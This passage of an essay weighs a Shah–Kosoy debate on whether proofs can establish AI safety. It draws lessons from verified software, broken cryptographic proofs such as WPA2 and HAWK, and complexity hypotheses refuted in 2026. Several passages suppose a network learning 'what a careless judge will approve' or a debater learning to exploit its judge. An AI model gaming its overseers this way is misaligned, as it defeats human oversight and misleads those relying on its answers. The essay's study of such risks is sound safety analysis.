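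London's Millennium Bridge is a harder case for Kosoy. It swayed sideways under the crowds on its opening day in June 2000 and closed two days later. Its engineers understood resonance, but they hadn't allowed for people who adjust their steps to a moving deck and so push it further. They couldn't have derived this from the equations for the steel, because it is a fact about pedestrians. Theory did help with the repair, once the engineers had measured how the pedestrians' push grew with the speed of the deck. They added this to the equations and calculated how much damping the bridge needed.

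### A definition of safety that doesn't pass the buck

Shah said that two things would be a significant reason to reconsider. One was a mathematical definition of safety that captures what people mean by the word without "passing the buck". Kosoy's example of a safe function, one whose action doesn't lose much long-term value, shows why this is difficult. The formula works once someone has defined long-term value, but defining it is most of the problem.

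The other was a program that Shah would trust to label any AI system "safe" or "unsafe". It could use unlimited computing power and reject some safe systems, but not too many. Kosoy asked whether a proved bound on regret would count if its assumptions were otherwise realistic. Shah thought it probably would, but added that the proof was hardly necessary, because realistic assumptions that captured safety would be enough.

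So Shah was mainly asking for better definitions and assumptions, which a more powerful theorem prover wouldn't supply. This matters more now that AI systems can prove very difficult theorems. They have made the theorem in a safety argument much easier to prove, but the work Shah thought was hardest still has to be done.

### Kosoy's replies to the premises

Kosoy accepted the first premise but thought it proved little, since every theory has to assume something. Kosoy answered the second by saying that "a human thinking for a day is safe" can itself be a mathematical assumption, with a function representing the human.

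Kosoy argued against the third that powerful learning doesn't seem to need complicated assumptions. Deep learning works on images, sound, games and protein folding with little or no change to the algorithm. If it depended on a very complex property of the world, all these domains would have to share that property, and a fairly simple algorithm would have to contain it. Kosoy thought it more likely that a simple assumption is enough.

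This is a good reason to expect that there are simple assumptions under which networks learn well. It is less clear that equally simple assumptions would be enough to prove them safe. An algorithm that can learn to predict how proteins fold can also learn what a careless judge will approve. A theorem about learning would apply in both cases, so it would not by itself show that a network is safe.

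The third premise is also appealing partly because informal assumptions often don't state which inputs they cover. Someone who says that a human thinking for a day is safe is probably picturing an ordinary day, without an adversary who has prepared a thousand misleading proposals. The mathematical version has to state which inputs it covers, and if it covers all of them, it is much less believable because it claims more. An informal argument that relies on the same human to review an adversary's proposals also needs this stronger claim, though its author may not notice.

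### Whether experiments can replace theorems

Shah thought confidence in safety usually comes from tests. Kosoy answered that tests alone can't show what will happen in a new situation. Engineers test a Mars spacecraft's modules on Earth, but they need theory to know what those tests imply about Mars.

Shah agreed that people need some way to extrapolate but denied that it had to be a theorem. For example, people make sandwiches from ingredients in arrangements they've never seen, and programmers write code that works without proving anything. Kosoy replied that a programmer's reasoning about a simple task is close enough to a proof that the programmer could write one out. For harder tasks, such as solving systems of equations or tracking a moving object, Kosoy used algorithms because someone had proved that they work.

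Shah also appealed to limited time to defend working on a narrower version of the alignment problem. In Shah's example, someone has to say whether 21 coin flips produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each flip with probability 1 per cent. Another makes no errors but has only a 50 per cent chance of being finished in time. Using the first gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time, while relying on the second, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time. Kosoy agreed that under time pressure it might be better to combine imperfect models, data and informal reasoning, but saw no reason to give up on realistic models so soon.

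By the end they agreed that theory is useful, that people often apply theorems whose assumptions are false, and that a proof can't show its own assumptions are true. Kosoy considered it plausible, but far from certain, that safe AI requires mathematical theory. They still disagreed about whether a search for realistic assumptions was likely to succeed.

People on both sides have since made their cases more specific. In a later discussion on LessWrong, a defender of theorems proposed starting with assumptions weak enough to hold in many possible universes, then checking each result by experiment before adding stronger ones. A critic there imagined a team with a machine-checked proof that treats training as a smooth path described by differential equations. In the critic's example, real training moves in small jumps, and at a point where the path could go either way, a jump takes the network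 in the direction the equations had excluded. Another participant thought researchers should work on getting more than one attempt. Andrew Dickson's criticism of guaranteed safe AI extends Shah's worry to human bodies and societies. Researchers planning safety cases for debate follow Kosoy in proving what they can and listing the rest as claims that need evidence.

### The record of verified software

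The second and third premises are partly about what happens when people rely on formal assumptions, which programmers have done for decades. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three co-authors found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate data across several computers. The systems' developers had proved the central protocols correct, but some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

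Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. Chapar's proof, for example, required a network that never delivers a message twice, but the program used a protocol that sometimes does. In another case, a tool reported that a program was correct after the prover had crashed.

Shah's conclusion was right about these systems, since each had at least one false bridging assumption, but the second premise doesn't explain why those assumptions were false. "Messages may arrive twice" is as easy to write in mathematics as "messages arrive once". The programmers had overlooked something, which is at least as easy to do in informal reasoning.

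Fonseca and co-authors also spent months searching for errors in the verified protocols and found none, although bug reports for similar unverified systems did include such errors. The false assumptions concerned a small part of the software, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified code. The researchers therefore built a testing tool for those places, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

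Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have a similar record. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs by testing compilers with randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose main translation steps come with a machine-checked proof. They found some errors in its unverified parts, but in about six years of processor time they couldn't make the version then in development produce wrong code. They were able to do so with every other compiler they tested.

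The Wi-Fi proof failed in a different way. In 2005 researchers proved that the WPA2 handshake, in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key, keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could replay one message of the handshake and make the device install the same key again. Reinstalling the key reset a counter that must have a different value for every packet, so the device encrypted two packets with the same stream of random-looking bits.

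Suppose the stream is 1010 and the packets are 1100 and 0110. Adding the stream to each packet, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives 0110 and 1100. An eavesdropper who adds these gets 1010, which is also the sum of the original packets. The stream has cancelled out, so anyone who can guess one packet can read the other.

The attacker never learned the key, so the theorem was still true. But it didn't cover when a device installs the key, and people had assumed that a secret key was enough to keep their data secret. Manufacturers corrected their software, and in 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a proof for a more detailed model that includes key installation and the counters. The first proof had left out key installation, which was important and could be formalised.

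### Random oracles and false proofs

Cryptographers usually prove security by reduction. They show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, then assume that nobody can solve that problem. Many of these proofs also need an assumption about hash functions, which turn any input into a short, scrambled-looking number. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed treating the hash function as a random oracle, a box that gives every new input an independent random answer.

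This is the best evidence for Shah's third premise. The informal assumption, that a good hash function has no pattern an attacker can use, has been true of most schemes in practice. The formal version, that the function is random, is false for every real hash function, because a fixed program isn't random. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved that this difference can make a scheme insecure. In simplified form, they described a signature scheme that reveals its secret key to anyone who submits a short program that predicts the hash function. If the function is truly random, no such program exists and the scheme is secure. A real hash function is itself a short program, so an attacker can submit it.

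Nobody would build that scheme, and the three researchers disagreed about what their result meant for practice. For years, critics found only artificial examples like it. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a much more natural one. They studied the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces a checker's random questions with the hash of what the prover has written so far. The prover should not be able to plan for a question before committing to an answer.

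Their target was a well-known protocol for proving that a program produces a certain output. They wrote a program that computes the hash function itself, which lets a dishonest prover prepare for the question and "prove" a false output. The attack works with any hash function, and it can turn an ordinary program into one that behaves identically but lets the prover "prove" a false output. The attacker must be able to choose the program, and developers can defend against the attack by using a hash that takes more computation than the program can perform. But nothing in the random oracle model proof showed that they needed this defense.

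Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had questioned the value of such proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. They pointed to a widely used encryption scheme whose security proof had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years. They also objected to reductions too loose to guarantee anything at realistic key sizes. Suppose a problem takes 2^128 steps to solve, and a reduction turns an attack into a solution that takes 2^60 times as long as the attack. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2^68 steps, and a well-funded attacker might be able to carry out a longer one.

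Goldreich replied in 2006 that cryptography needs precise definitions and proofs, because testing a scheme against known attacks teaches its designer nothing about unknown ones. But he distrusted proofs that rely on random oracles. Koblitz and Menezes trusted random oracles, and were reassured that the best experts could find only contrived counterexamples. The 2025 attack supports Goldreich's distrust and shows that the experts' failure to find a natural counterexample was weaker evidence than Koblitz and Menezes thought.

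### The break of HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme intended to remain secure against quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into another. In the talk slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) observes that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over time while the assumptions behind them became "less clean". For example, the designers introduced a new problem for the proof that nobody can forge signatures, and later had to amend the problem by declaring more of the lattice's known symmetries trivial.

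Claude Mythos Preview, an AI system, found a symmetry in HAWK that the designers had not exploited, and the resulting attack became public on 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but didn't know whether anyone could. The model, working with one researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack breaks the smallest version of HAWK in 2^38 steps instead of the expected 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest calculation an attacker has to do, and that they withdrew HAWK on 29 July.

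The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would have restored the intended security, but small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. The assumption was also an acknowledged weak point. In May 2026 the American standards agency NIST had asked for more analysis of this lattice problem in the number systems HAWK used.

Attacks can depend on false assumptions too. In June 2026 four researchers proposed a much faster attack on HAWK, based on four number-theoretic assumptions that they called very plausible. Saarinen tried the attack with the help of AI systems and found in about two days that one of the assumptions was apparently false. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts in dimension 8 and in none of 51 attempts in dimension 16. The dimension 16 result is weak evidence, since 51 attempts at the dimension 8 rate would usually produce no successes.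 Stronger evidence came from a quantity that governs how often the step fails. It rose from about 242 to about 87,000 when the dimension doubled, and the attack needed it to grow far more slowly.

### The hardness assumptions that fell in 2026

Several famous assumptions about how long computations must take have also been refuted. These were mathematical conjectures rather than claims about a real system, but researchers used them in much the same way. They couldn't prove the conjectures but found them plausible and derived hundreds of results from them.

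3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all be true, when each condition involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, states that the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute ETH. Their running time is about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), ignoring a constant in the exponent. This exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, but extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, whereas the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

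Many of the results derived from ETH need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), a weaker conjecture from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. The table gives running times that each hypothesis rules out. In it, o(n) means any term that becomes negligible compared with n, 0.99 could be any number below 1, and 0.49 could be any number below 0.5.

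| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^0.99) |
| Finding a route through all n points of a flat network | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^0.49) |
| Choosing one point from each of k rows so that all are connected | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^0.99) |

The last row loses more than the others, because SH can't detect the extra factor of log k.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis in the same month. The hypothesis was that deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. The paper presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that takes only about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers this saves less than 2 per cent, even ignoring constant factors that may well make the algorithm slower. The same method refutes a similar hypothesis about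 finding the shortest paths in a network.

Researchers had used the 3SUM hypothesis to argue that many geometric problems take quadratic time, and those results lost their support. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) recovers many of them from another unproved hypothesis, with almost the same proofs. The theorems connecting the problems also remained true. When A was thought to be hard, a proof that a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A was a reason to think B was hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that once B has a fast algorithm, the same proof gives a faster way to solve A.

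Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, published notes from two years earlier explaining why people had believed these hypotheses. Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and such algorithms would have made many other problems easier. Gasarch wished there were stronger evidence, such as the theorem that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Of four favourite assumptions, only the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true. Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of it in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, and notes elsewhere that many experts had doubted the conjecture.

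One out of four is a poor record for expert judgement, but it exaggerates how often such assumptions are false, because we mostly hear about the ones that AI systems settled. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and solved about a tenth of them, according to Aaronson, and it did not settle the best-known assumption, that P differs from NP. Fortnow (2026) adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the consequences people drew from ETH may still be true even though ETH is false.

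### How far either field resembles AI alignment

These fields support Shah's conclusion more than they support the argument for it. Someone who makes ten independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about at least one, whether or not the assumptions are formal. The consequences of a false assumption varied widely in these fields. The failure of ETH changed some exponents slightly, HAWK lost about half of its effective key length, and the prover in the Fiat–Shamir attack could prove a false statement. A false assumption in a safety proof could have consequences like any of these, which is why Kosoy wanted to calculate the effect of a violation in advance.

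Verified software is encouraging mainly because the unverified part was small. Fonseca and co-authors could read the code between the protocol and the network line by line. In a safety case for debate, the unverified part includes the human judges, the model that simulates them and whatever training did to the neural network. A proof can remove errors from the rules of the debate, as the proofs about Verdi and IronFleet apparently did for their protocols, but it would leave far more unverified than those proofs did.

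Programmers and cryptographers can also redesign a system until a proof applies to it, for example by replacing a weak hash function. Alignment researchers can change the questions they ask people, and perhaps how they train networks, but they can't choose a different kind of human judgement. They also lack an agreed specification of safety. "Nobody without the key can forge a signature" captures most of what people want from a signature scheme, but Shah's request for a definition of safety still has no comparable answer.

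Cryptography is the closer comparison in one respect, because its designers expect an intelligent opponent to look for exceptions. They publish their schemes, invite attacks and place more trust in the schemes that survive. A successful attack is often easy to confirm. For example, anyone could run the attack on the small version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key. There may be no similar way to confirm that a debater has learned to exploit a judge on questions whose answers nobody knows. HAWK's designers could also withdraw it before anyone depended on it, and Wi-Fi manufacturers could send out corrected software, but developers of a very capable AI system may not get the chance to withdraw or correct it.

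The events of 2026 also make it less reassuring that an assumption has survived scrutiny. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the 3SUM hypothesis had lasted for decades, before AI systems found what people had missed. Most bridging assumptions in alignment have had much less scrutiny than either. Researchers can use the same AI systems to attack these assumptions, but only those stated precisely enough for a counterexample to refute them. "This argument is stable for ρ = 4" is precise enough, unlike "human judges are good enough".
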